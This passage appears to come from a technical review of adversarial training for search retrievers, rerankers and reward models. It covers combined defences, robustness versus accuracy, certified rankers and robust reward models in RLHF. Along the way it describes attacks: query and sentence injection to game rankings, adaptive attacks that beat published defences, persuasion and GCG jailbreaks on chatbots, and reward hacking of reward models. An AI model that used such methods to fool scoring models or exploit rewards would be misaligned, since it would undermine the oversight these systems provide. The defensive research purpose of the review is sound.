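Adversarial training increases the compute an attacker needs, but doesn't cap the attack's success rate. In one experiment by Howe and colleagues, a small amount of adversarial training reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10% at a fixed amount of attacker compute, but the rate rose smoothly again as the attacker used more. At every model size they tested, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's compute favoured the attacker.

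### Attacks adapted to the defence

Giving the attacker a larger budget doesn't change the kinds of edit it uses. Carlini and colleagues consider it essential to test a defence with attacks adapted to it, and give gradient masking as a typical reason. A defence can make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model, so a gradient-based attack fails even though another attack would work.

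HotFlip training could in principle mask gradients, since it trains directly on swaps that the gradient suggests. But masking alone couldn't explain its gains against the unified study's two gradient-free attacks. On the reward model with strong HotFlip training, random edits succeed 30.3% of the time instead of 93.3%, and MLM swaps take 140 steps instead of 48.6.

Tamber and colleagues also ran each search against the trained model instead of reusing texts that had fooled the base model, so their attacks partly adapt to the defence. They didn't design new attacks to target what each training method leaves out.

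Adapting an attack to the defence can make it much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adapted attacks got past 12 defences for language models more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The effect was smaller in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which attacks search systems. Adding a reranker reduced the share of attacks that reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. When the attacker also optimised for a reranker's score, the share rose to 79.4%, but optimisation took about three times as long.

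Sentence-injection training in the unified study uses unrelated sentences, so an attacker could instead insert one on the same topic as the query, as CRAFT does. The loss for query-injection training lets a passage containing the query score almost as high as the relevant one, so an attacker could insert the query and might then need only a few token swaps to rank first. The study tests insertions and swaps separately, so it doesn't show how well injection training works against the two together.

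## Combining training methods

Each training method stops the score from rising in some directions around a text and leaves it free to rise in others. As a rough simplification, suppose a model's score were

$$s = r + a\,g + b\,u$$

where $r$ is the passage's relevance, $g$ is the share of its words that are garbled, and $u$ is the share that has nothing to do with the query. Training against typos changes only $g$, so it pushes $a$ down to zero or below and leaves $b$ where it was. An advertisement changes $u$ and can still raise the score. Real models are less tidy, because the same parameters handle garbled and unrelated text. Training on one can therefore change how the model responds to the other, for better or worse.

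The obvious remedy is to train against several attacks at once. Earlier research on image classifiers found that this works, though usually not as well as training a separate model for each attack.

### When one kind of robustness competes with another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. They considered attacks on a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every number, but each only slightly. An $\ell_1$ attack has a limit on the total change and can apply all of it to one number.

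In their example, a classifier predicts whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.02, the sum averages 200 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. The table shows the effect of each attack when the label is +1.

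| The classifier relies on | All features shifted by 0.04 ($\ell_\infty$) | One feature changed by 2 ($\ell_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| the strong feature | 1 → 0.96, still correct | 1 → −1, wrong |
| the sum of the weak features | average 200 → −200, nearly always wrong | average 200 → 198, hardly any effect |

Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't help. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for attacks of these sizes, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. Their proof covers one artificial dataset, and attacks on text have no such numerical limits on size. The proof shows that robustness to different attacks can conflict, but not that robustness to typos conflicts with robustness to advertisements.

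The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, and a model trained against $\ell_1$ attacks classified 66.2% correctly under $\ell_1$ attacks. A single model could therefore get at most 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either attack for each image. Against this attacker, the best model trained on both attacks got 61.1%, while the model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks got 16.4%. Across the experiments, protecting a model against several attacks usually lowered accuracy by 5–10 percentage points compared with models trained against a single attack.

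Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies. "Max" builds every type of attack for each image and trains on the most damaging one, while "avg" trains on all of them. Maini, Wong and Kolter found both unreliable in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). Their tests also included $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the straight-line distance from the original image, making three types in all. Against the worst of the three, max gave higher accuracy than avg on handwritten digits (42.1% vs. 34.9%) but lower accuracy on CIFAR10 (34.9% vs. 40.6%).

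Part of the problem is that the attacks search separately, although they move in different directions even from the same gradient. With a gradient of (4, 3) and a step size of 1, the $\ell_\infty$ attack moves by (1, 1), the $\ell_2$ attack by (0.8, 0.6) and the $\ell_1$ attack by (1, 0). Maini and colleagues replaced the separate searches with one that tries all three moves at every step and keeps whichever raises the loss most. Training on the resulting examples raised accuracy to 58.4% on the digits and 47.0% on CIFAR10. Compared with avg on CIFAR10, the new model lost about one point against each of the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks but gained 5.5 points against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, where avg had been weakest.

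An attacker can also apply two attacks to the same input. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on models trained on both pixel noise and small rotations or shifts of the image, using weaker versions of both attacks at once. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one attack per image and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. On handwritten digits, combining them lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. The equivalent for a search model would be a passage with both an inserted query and a few swapped words.

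### The combined recipe

Tamber and colleagues combined four of their five training methods. They left out paraphrasing because it had given the weakest protection by itself. For each text, the procedure draws one manipulation at random: a rudimentary edit, a HotFlip swap or an injection. It also applies a PGD shift to the embeddings of all the tokens. In the earlier notation, with $P$ for the penalty on the manipulation drawn and $w$ for its usual weight, the loss is

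$$L(X)+L(X+\delta)+2w\,P$$

Each penalty's weight is doubled because PGD training counts the ordinary loss twice, once on the clean embeddings and once on the shifted ones. Without the doubling, each penalty would matter half as much relative to the rest of the loss.

Drawing one manipulation per text takes less compute than applying all three. Based on the earlier estimates of extra passes through the network, and assuming the three manipulations are equally likely, combined training takes about 4.3 passes per text, compared with one for ordinary training and seven for applying all three. Tramèr and Boneh identified this kind of growth as an open problem, since the compute needed for both max and avg rises in proportion to the number of attacks.

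The saving also weakens each method. A penalty applied to only a third of the texts has, on average, about a third of the influence it had when that method was used alone at the same strength.

Even with one manipulation per text, the combined runs took the most compute, about 20 GPU-hours for the retriever and 160 for the reranker, because both PGD and HotFlip need extra gradients.

### How the combined models compare

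The table compares the combined models, trained at medium strength, with the base models and the best single method for each attack. For edit attacks, the best method is the one with the highest average number of steps, shown in brackets after the success rate. As before, a failed attempt counts as 512 steps.

| Attack | Base model | Best single method, medium | Combined, medium | Best single method, high |
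|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | | | | |
| Rudimentary | 99.7% (62.7) | 94.8% (161), rudimentary | 93.5% (163) | 78.0% (263), rudimentary |
| HotFlip swaps | 100% (16.2) | 100% (20.3), rudimentary | 100% (24.2) | 100% (24.3), rudimentary |
| MLM swaps | 100% (33.9) | 100% (38.5), rudimentary | 100% (44.0) | 99.7% (46.2), rudimentary |
| Sentence injection | 31.2% | 10.2%, injection | 10.4% | 4.48%, injection |
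| Query injection | 4.31% | 1.70%, injection | 1.28% | 0.97%, injection |
| **Reranker** | | | | |
| Rudimentary | 94.2% (122) | 75.6% (270), rudimentary | 80.8% (273) | 30.2% (450), rudimentary |
| HotFlip swaps | 97.9% (61.8) | 88.3% (178), HotFlip | 94.5% (151) | 89.0% (188), HotFlip |
| MLM swaps | 93.8% (87.6) | 90.7% (115), rudimentary | 92.4% (116) | 88.7% (138), rudimentary |
| Sentence injection | 21.1% | 0.20%, injection | 0.32% | 0.39%, injection |
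| Query injection | 3.08% | 0.03%, injection | 0.03% | 0.05%, injection |
| **Reward model** | | | | |
| Rudimentary | 93.3% (97.9) | 67.0% (256), rudimentary | 62.7% (276) | 29.7% (408), rudimentary |
| HotFlip swaps | 95.3% (93.8) | 68.3% (258), HotFlip | 64.7% (272) | 42.0% (382), HotFlip |
| MLM swaps | 99.3% (48.6) | 97.0% (76.2), HotFlip | 97.0% (83.1) | 89.7% (140), HotFlip |
| Sentence injection | 2.33% | 0.03%, injection | 0.03% | 0.02%, injection |

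The main advantage of the combined models is that they resist more kinds of attack. At medium strength, rudimentary training protects the retriever against random edits about as well as the combination does, but sentence injection still succeeds 29.5% of the time. Injection training protects well against sentence injection but less well against random edits. Against each type of attack, the combined retriever does about as well as the better of the two retrievers trained with a single method.

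At medium strength, the combined models also withstand more edits than any single method in eight of the nine comparisons. Some of these leads are tiny, such as 163 steps against 161, and a second training run could easily reverse them. Which model looks more robust can also depend on the measure. Random edits succeed more often on the combined reranker than on the one with rudimentary training (80.8% against 75.6%), but the successful attacks take slightly more steps.

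Combined training is most clearly worse than a single training method on the reranker, where HotFlip swaps need 151 steps after combined training and 178 after HotFlip training alone. Injection training is also very slightly better than combined training against inserted sentences on both search models.

For each kind of model, one training method at high strength matches or beats the combination on all three edit attacks. This method is rudimentary training for the retriever and reranker, and HotFlip training for the reward model. But none of these methods is a good general defence at this strength. Inserted sentences still raise the score 27.3% of the time on the retriever, 23.4% on the reranker and 1.04% on the reward model, compared with 0.03% for the reward model trained with the combination.

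A fairer comparison would test these specialized models against one trained with combined methods at high strength. Tamber and colleagues trained such reward models for their RLHF experiments, but their tables don't include attack results for them.

### Complementary methods or just more training pressure?

Tamber and colleagues describe the four methods they combined as complementary. The evidence for this is good for injections and edits, because no single method protected the search models well against both at any strength they tried. It is much less clear that all four are needed.

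The gains from the single methods seem to roughly add up on the retriever but overlap heavily on the reward model. On the retriever, rudimentary training raises the number of HotFlip swaps needed by 4.1, HotFlip training by 2.2 and PGD training by 1.2, while injection training lowers it by 0.2. These changes total 7.3, and the combined model gains 8.0. On the reward model, the same four methods add about 82, 164, 29 and 48 swaps, for a total of 324, but the combined model gains only 178, little more than HotFlip training alone. The 512-swap limit leaves less room for large gains to add up, so it may exaggerate the overlap.

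Each method has less influence in combined training than it does alone. This could explain the reranker's weaker result against HotFlip, since 151 steps is close to the 146 that HotFlip training achieves alone at half its medium weight. But the retriever doesn't lose protection against inserted sentences. Injection training alone, at a quarter of the medium weight, leaves a success rate of 18.1%. In the combined model it has roughly a third of its usual influence, and the success rate is 10.4%, about the same as with injection training alone at full weight. Some of that protection probably comes from the other methods.

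Another possibility is that any extra penalty makes the score less sensitive to small changes in a text, whichever manipulation the penalty uses. If so, using one method at higher strength would work as well as combining methods. The high-strength results fit this explanation for edits but not for injections.

The direct way to test what each method contributes is to remove one at a time and retrain, which the January 2026 version of the study does not do. This would take four more training runs for each kind of model, or about 80 GPU-hours for the retriever. The remaining penalties would have to apply to the same share of the texts as before, because otherwise removing one method would also strengthen the others. The most useful comparison might be between the full recipe and rudimentary edits plus injection, which together take little compute, need no gradients with respect to the input,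 and cover both broad types of attack. If these two methods did nearly as well as the full recipe, HotFlip and PGD would be hard to justify for robustness alone.

Leaving out paraphrasing may also have a drawback that these tests can't detect, because none of the study's attacks rewrites a whole text in different words. Paraphrases clearly lowered the accuracy of leading reward models in reWordBench, and the combined recipe includes no direct training against paraphrases.

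### A cleaner test on chatbots

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and compared a mixture of two kinds of manipulation with each kind alone. One kind rewords the request with persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority. The other shifts the request's token embeddings, much as PGD training does. Their main method, also called MixAT, applies the shift to a reworded request in half of the training batches and to the original request in the other half. A variant called DualAT uses only one of the two manipulations in each batch.

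Each model was tested on 40 harmful requests, both as written and with six attacks. The worst-case success rate is the share of requests for which at least one version got a harmful answer. The table also shows how many of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests each model answered, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly robust.

| Training | Zephyr-7B: worst-case success | Zephyr-7B: harmless answered | Llama3-8B: worst-case success | Llama3-8B: harmless answered |
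|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Embedding shifts only | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, kept apart (DualAT) | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Both, stacked (MixAT) | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT plus GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Most of MixAT's improvement comes from combining reworded requests with embedding shifts. On Zephyr, training on reworded requests alone cut the success rate of the rewording attack to 2.5% but left GCG, the gradient-guided attack, at 55.0%. Training on embedding shifts alone cut GCG to 12.5% but left rewording at 25.0%. Longer training doesn't explain MixAT's better results, since it trained for 300 steps and the shifts-only model for 760.

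Stacking seems to help further, but the sample is small. On Zephyr, DualAT and MixAT differ by three requests out of 40. The paper's text also gives MixAT's rate on Zephyr as 12.5%, which is one request lower than the rate in its table.

Refusals account for some of the apparent robustness, at least on Llama, where MixAT answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests. They can't account for all of it, because on Zephyr MixAT answered more harmless requests than the model trained only on shifts and gave far fewer harmful answers.

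Here too, a model trained against one attack resisted that attack best. An earlier Zephyr model trained on GCG suffixes resisted GCG completely, but reworded requests succeeded against it 65.0% of the time. Adding GCG to a tenth of MixAT's training samples reduced GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 12.5% to 2.5%. It also raised training time on one H200 GPU from about 2 hours to 16, because each GCG sample needed a 100-step search. The recipe for scoring models avoids most of this extra time by making only one HotFlip swap per text.

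The scoring models in the unified study would do poorly on the worst-case measure. MLM swaps alone fool the combined reward model in 97.0% of attempts, so at most 3% of the rejected responses could survive every edit attack within 512 steps. For the combined retriever, the figure is zero. These attacks are allowed far more attempts per text than most of the chatbot attacks, so their success rates aren't comparable with theirs. The *MixAT* approach could still be adapted by training a scoring model on embedding shifts applied to a passage that already contains an injected sentence or query. This would prepare the model more directly for an attacker who inserts text and then adjusts the wording.

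## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs

The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes text-scoring models less accurate on clean inputs. According to a well-known argument, it should, because it adds a second goal to the model's training. In one study of rerankers, plain adversarial training lowered accuracy, while the unified study mostly found small gains.

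### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data. Their dataset is much like the one in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, with one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak ones. The average of the weak features predicts the label more than 99% of the time, so a model trained only for accuracy will rely on them, even though an attacker can reverse them all with small shifts.

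Suppose there are 100 examples. The strong feature is wrong in five of them, where it disagrees with the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only one mistake, so it must side with the weak features in at least four of those five. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95 examples by shifting the weak features. The classifier can't tell these from the five genuine cases, so it again sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time, and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's error rate on clean inputs is $\delta$, then

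$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can get at most 76% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% both on clean inputs and under attack. More training data wouldn't remove the trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs it gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right at first but an attacker can push across the decision boundary:

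$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

This equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't show that reducing one error raises the other. To show that this can happen, they cut a line into stripes with alternating labels, each as wide as the largest shift $\epsilon$ the attacker can make. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but the attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

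The conflict depends on how far the attacker can move a point. If the stripes were 20 times as wide, only about 10% of points would be within $\epsilon$ of an edge, so the classifier that learns the stripes would have a robust error of about 10% and still no natural error. The example also counts a moved point as an error even though the classifier labels its new position correctly.

### The same two errors in ranking

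*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* applies this division to search. The natural ranking error is the share of documents not at their true rank. The boundary ranking error is the share that are at their true rank but that an attacker can move with an allowed edit.

Take ten documents, each from the results of a different query. (In a single list, one document can't be out of place by itself, because another must be in its place.) One is misranked. The other nine are ranked correctly, but an attacker could move three of them by swapping in synonyms. The robust error is then

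$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{3}{10}=\frac{4}{10}$$

Search datasets rarely give the true rank of every document, so the boundary error can't be measured directly during training. The paper's main theorem shows that this error is at most the share of documents that some edit can move, whether or not they started in the right place. That share doesn't depend on the true ranks. In the example, the share is 3/10 if the misranked document can't be moved and 4/10 if it can.

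The limit therefore exceeds the boundary error by at most the natural error. The paper calls this sufficiently tight, but the gap may be large. In a list of a hundred passages, probably only a few are at exactly their true rank, so the natural error is large. The limit also treats a move from 90th place to 89th the same as a move from 90th to first.

**The training loss.** The method, called PIAT, combines two losses:

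$$L=\lambda L_{\text{natural}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adversarial}}$$

The first is the softmax cross-entropy that search models ordinarily use. The second compares the model's ranking of a set of candidates before and after an attack on some of them, and requires no relevance labels. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.5. They used a PRADA-style attack that replaced up to 20 words with synonyms in each of ten passages per query, for 100,000 training queries.

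The researchers tried three versions of the second loss. One is the KL divergence between the two sets of scores, as in the consistency penalty for listwise rerankers. The others, ListNet and ListMLE, compare whole orderings. The paper's reason for trying these is that the KL divergence may react too weakly when a single document jumps up the list. Suppose three passages score 2, 1 and 0, and an attack raises the last to 1.5, so that it overtakes the second. The KL divergence is only 0.14. ListMLE instead measures how improbable the original order is under the new scores, choosing one passage at a time from the top:

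$$-\ln\left(\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{1.5}}\times\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{1.5}}\right)\approx 1.65$$

The loss would be 0.72 with the original scores, so the attack more than doubles it. ListMLE isn't zero even for an unchanged list, so it also trains the model to spread its scores further apart in their existing order.

A loss that penalises changes to the model's own ranking also preserves the mistakes in that ranking. In the ten-document example, it would penalise an edit that moved the misranked document to its correct place. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the same weakness in TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues based on the two types of error they distinguish. TRADES pulls the outputs for clean and attacked inputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong. PIAT relies on the natural loss to correct such mistakes.

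The researchers tested their method on a BERT reranker with 1,000 MS MARCO queries, attacking nine passages per query that ranked between 11th and 100th. They measured accuracy with MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank), which scores a query 1 if the first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, with 0 if it ranks below tenth. They counted an attack as successful if the passage rose in the ranking at all.

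| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonym swaps | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, KL divergence | 0.3860 | 0.3686 | 41.2% |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |

Plain adversarial training, which adds attacked passages to the training data, lowers clean MRR@10 by 2.3%. ListNet, a list-based loss, does much better against the attack and scores slightly higher than ordinary training on clean inputs. That clean gain isn't marked as statistically significant, though the gain from ListMLE, another list-based loss, is. The same pattern appears on two other rerankers, ConvKNRM and PROP, so there is good evidence that list-based losses avoid the usual drop in clean accuracy and weaker evidence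 that they improve it.

PIAT still has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In tests with $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8, very low values noticeably reduced accuracy for little extra robustness, while very high values considerably reduced robustness for little extra accuracy.

Every test used the same kind of synonym attack as the training. The results therefore don't show how much protecting a model against typos or injected sentences would reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

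### Guarantees and their price

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Certified defences avoid this by proving that no attack of a given kind can succeed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced CertDR, which they describe as the first attempt at a certified defence for ranking, in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. CertDR certifies a ranked list if no document from below position $K$ can enter the top $K$, whichever of its words the attacker replaces with synonyms from a known list.

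CertDR uses randomised smoothing. It replaces every word in a document with a random choice from a set of similar words, scores the result, and averages the scores over many such versions. A synonym swap has a limited effect on this average because the old and new words have mostly the same possible replacements. If the two sets of replacements share a fraction $o$ of their members, and the attacker changes $E$ words, the average score can rise by at most

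$$1-o^{E}$$

(The actual formula allows a different overlap for each word.) Scores run from 0 to 1. With an overlap of 95% and five changed words, the limit is 0.23, so CertDR can certify the top ten only if the tenth document scores more than 0.23 above the eleventh. With 20 changed words, the gap must exceed 0.64. Few lists are likely to have such a large gap between those two documents.

CertDR greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. On the BERT reranker in the PIAT experiments, it lowered clean MRR@10 from 0.3831 to 0.3202, about seven times the loss from plain adversarial training. In their own tests on longer MS MARCO documents, Wu and colleagues measured a drop from 0.4428 to 0.3635, or to 0.2259 without extra training on randomly altered documents. CertDR's smoothing replaces words in every document, attacked or not, so the reranker loses some of the exact wording it normally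 uses to judge relevance.

The guarantee also doesn't cover typos, inserted sentences or synonyms missing from the list. A top-ten guarantee still allows a passage to climb from 90th place to 20th, and in the PIAT tests, 56.9% of attacked passages on certified lists moved up the ranking. A certified ranking can also be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the ranking is stable.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later certified ranker, hides a random selection of words instead of replacing them with synonyms. If most words are hidden, each version shows few of the attacker's edits, and the defender doesn't need to know which synonyms the attacker might use. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. It also cuts PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%, and lowers MRR@10 and NDCG@10 by only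 1–2%. They put CertDR's loss at 3–5%, well below what the two earlier papers measured, so the loss clearly depends on the set-up.

The proof behind these certificates contains an error. Suppose RobustMask leaves five words of a 50-word passage visible in each version, and the attacker changes one word. The changed word is visible in a tenth of the versions. If it raises the score from 0 to 1 in all of those, the average rises by 0.1, which is the correct limit. The theorem multiplies this limit by the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words, about one in 2.1 million, so its limit is far below what the attacker can achieve. The published certification algorithm includes the same factor and also estimates the scores of attacked passages from random edits instead of the most damaging ones. The 58% therefore isn't a proven guarantee. The lower success rate for PRADA is still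 evidence that masking helps, because it doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Effectiveness in the unified study

Tamber and colleagues conclude that models can be made robust without sacrificing effectiveness. The table shows average effectiveness at low, medium and high training strength, measured by NDCG@10 over 12 test sets for the search models and by preference accuracy over two benchmarks for the reward model. A dash means the study reports no such model.

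| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Rudimentary | 57.2 / 57.4 / 57.2 | 61.8 / 62.1 / 61.8 | 62.7 / 63.0 / 63.6 |
| HotFlip | 57.1 / 56.8 / 56.3 | 61.5 / 61.5 / 61.7 | 62.7 / 63.2 / 62.8 |
| PGD | 57.4 / 58.1 / 57.3 | 61.6 / 62.2 / 62.8 | 63.3 / 63.3 / 62.8 |
| Injection | 57.0 / 57.0 / 56.8 | 61.4 / 61.9 / 61.4 | 63.5 / 63.4 / 64.3 |
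| Paraphrasing | 57.2 / 57.2 / 57.3 | 61.9 / 62.3 / 62.2 | 62.8 / 62.7 / 62.8 |
| Combined | – / 57.7 / – | – / 62.4 / – | – / 62.9 / 62.9 |

Of the 30 search models trained with a single method, 21 score above their base model and five score below it. But of the 3B reward model's 15 versions, four score above the base and nine below. At medium strength, combined training lowers the 3B model's average from 63.3 to 62.9 but raises the 8B model's from 66.9 to 67.8. At high strength, the 8B model scores 67.1.

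These differences are small. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, so an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of roughly 1.1 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces this uncertainty, but a change of 0.4 points is still too small to mean much by itself. Some of the differences could also come from chance variation between training runs, as with the robustness results.

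The combined retriever improves on eight of the 12 search test sets and gets worse on four. Nearly half of its total gain comes from Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about climate change, where its score rises from 31.3 to 35.4. The combined reranker improves more consistently, with gains on ten test sets and losses on two. If each test set were equally likely to go up or down, ten or more would improve only about 2% of the time, and eight or more about 19% of the time. The evidence for a real gain is therefore stronger for the reranker than for the retriever, although this calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs.

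The average score can also rise when the score on one dataset falls sharply. With strong PGD training, the retriever's average rises from 57.0 to 57.3, but its score on Natural Questions falls from 51.6 to 42.5. Its scores also fall on SciFact, from 74.4 to 70.8, and on the financial questions in FiQA, from 40.7 to 38.6, but gains on other datasets make up for these losses. The fall on Natural Questions is particularly surprising because the retriever trained on questions from that dataset, and the study doesn't explain it. Strong PGD training also produces the best reranker in the table, whose score on Natural Questions rises from 57.0 to 58.3, so the retriever's fall isn't a general effect of such training.

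Strong HotFlip training is a poor trade-off for the retriever. It lowers the average score to 56.3 and the HotpotQA score from 69.7 to 66.5, but adds little extra protection against HotFlip swaps.

**Development loss.** Tamber and colleagues also cite the lower loss on held-out data, which they call the development set, as evidence that robustness and accuracy can improve together. These are the losses at medium strength, without the adversarial terms:

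| Model | None | Rudimentary | HotFlip | PGD | Injection | Paraphrasing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.879 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.866 |
| Reranker | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.658 | 0.630 | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| Reward model (3B) | 0.184 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.177 |

Part of this improvement comes from using this same loss to choose the training strengths. With enough strengths to choose from, some would probably beat the base model by luck.

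PGD's gains on the search models are less likely to be due to luck. PGD lowers the reranker's loss by 0.030, while every other single method lowers it by at most 0.008. For the retriever, PGD lowers the loss by 0.019 and the other single methods by at most 0.004. The reranker's improvement means that the probability it typically gives the relevant passage rises from about 52% to 53%. At medium strength, PGD also raises the benchmark averages, which Tamber and colleagues did not use to choose the strengths. They tuned the learning rate for the base model, which if anything favors the base model.

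The reward model's losses are harder to interpret. All 15 single-method versions have a lower loss than the base model, even some with a tiny extra penalty, yet most score lower on the benchmarks. This adds to the suspicion, raised earlier by the base model's low robustness, that it came from an unlucky training run. The 8B model is a cleaner test because it reused the training strengths chosen for the 3B model. Its loss falls from 0.157 to 0.154 at medium strength and rises to 0.158 at high strength, which is consistent with a small benefit from moderate training that disappears when training is stronger.

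### When perturbation helps and when it hurts

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. In the PIAT experiments, plain adversarial training replaced up to 20 words in passages that average 58 words. Replacing the same number of words with random synonyms lowered clean MRR@10 even further, to 0.3705, so the size of the change may matter more than whether an adversary chose it. The unified study makes only one edit per text, or shifts the embeddings very slightly. The studies also use different models, test data and measures of accuracy, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

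Tsipras and colleagues saw both effects in image classifiers. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added more images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. They explain the early gain as regularisation. A small training set contains accidental patterns, and perturbing the images makes it harder for the model to rely on them. This only works if a good model should ignore the perturbation anyway. With more data, the model can learn weak but real patterns, and the same perturbation then removes useful information. The larger gains from FreeLB on small language tasks fit this explanation, but neither the PIAT paper nor the unified study varied the amount of training data.

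*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that accurate models often rely on shortcuts that work only on data like their training data, so discouraging those shortcuts lowers accuracy on such data. If that were the main effect in the unified study, the gains should be larger on unfamiliar test sets. But the combined retriever's average gain is nearly the same on the five test sets that match its training sources (0.7 points) as on the other seven (0.8). The reranker's average gains, 0.6 and 1.1 points, fit this explanation slightly better.

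For text, the trade-off depends largely on whether the edit changes the right answer. Typos and unrelated sentences almost never do, so a model loses little by learning not to raise its score for them. Training against HotFlip swaps is riskier because HotFlip uses the gradient to find words that fit the query. In the earlier toy example, replacing "grow" with "coffee" made the passage slightly more relevant to a query about caffeine. Penalising such swaps may teach a retriever to give too little weight to topic words, which would explain why its average falls steadily from 57.1 to 56.3 as HotFlip training gets stronger. The reranker doesn't show this fall, perhaps because it processes the query and passage together and can better detect whether the new word belongs there.

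Embedding shifts carry a similar risk if they are large enough to blur words with similar vectors but different meanings. For example, "raises" and "lowers" appear in much the same contexts, but a passage saying that a drug raises blood pressure doesn't support the claim that the drug lowers it. Blurring such words could contribute to the fall on SciFact, where the queries are scientific claims. A developer could test for this by pairing passages that differ in one decisive word and checking whether the trained model still ranks the correct one higher.

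## Robust reward models in reinforcement learning

Developers harden reward models mainly to train better language models with them. But the attacks in the earlier tests don't much resemble the text a policy writes during training. A policy rarely makes typos and has little incentive to insert an unrelated sentence, so training with a reward model that resists such edits won't necessarily produce a better policy.

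In each round of RLHF, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The penalty is based on the log-ratio of the two models' token probabilities. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.25, the log-ratio is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Averaging the log-ratio over the generated tokens estimates the KL divergence per token, a common measure of drift. A 400-token response with an average log-ratio of 0.05 has a total of 20, so with $\beta=0.01$ the penalty is 0.2. Drifting that far improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than 0.2.

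A reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls is better evidence of reward hacking than policy drift, since a policy can't improve without changing.

### Training on a reward model's own failures

**Adv-RM.** Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to find unusual, poor responses that score high. Its reward comes from two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$:

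$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-25 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the average score that the target gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt, and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. (The paper subtracts a constant of −25, which would add 25, but the text makes clear that the second line should be a deduction.) If $\lambda$ is 10 and $T$ is 0, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 2 on both gets −18. The policy therefore learns to write text that only the target scores highly.

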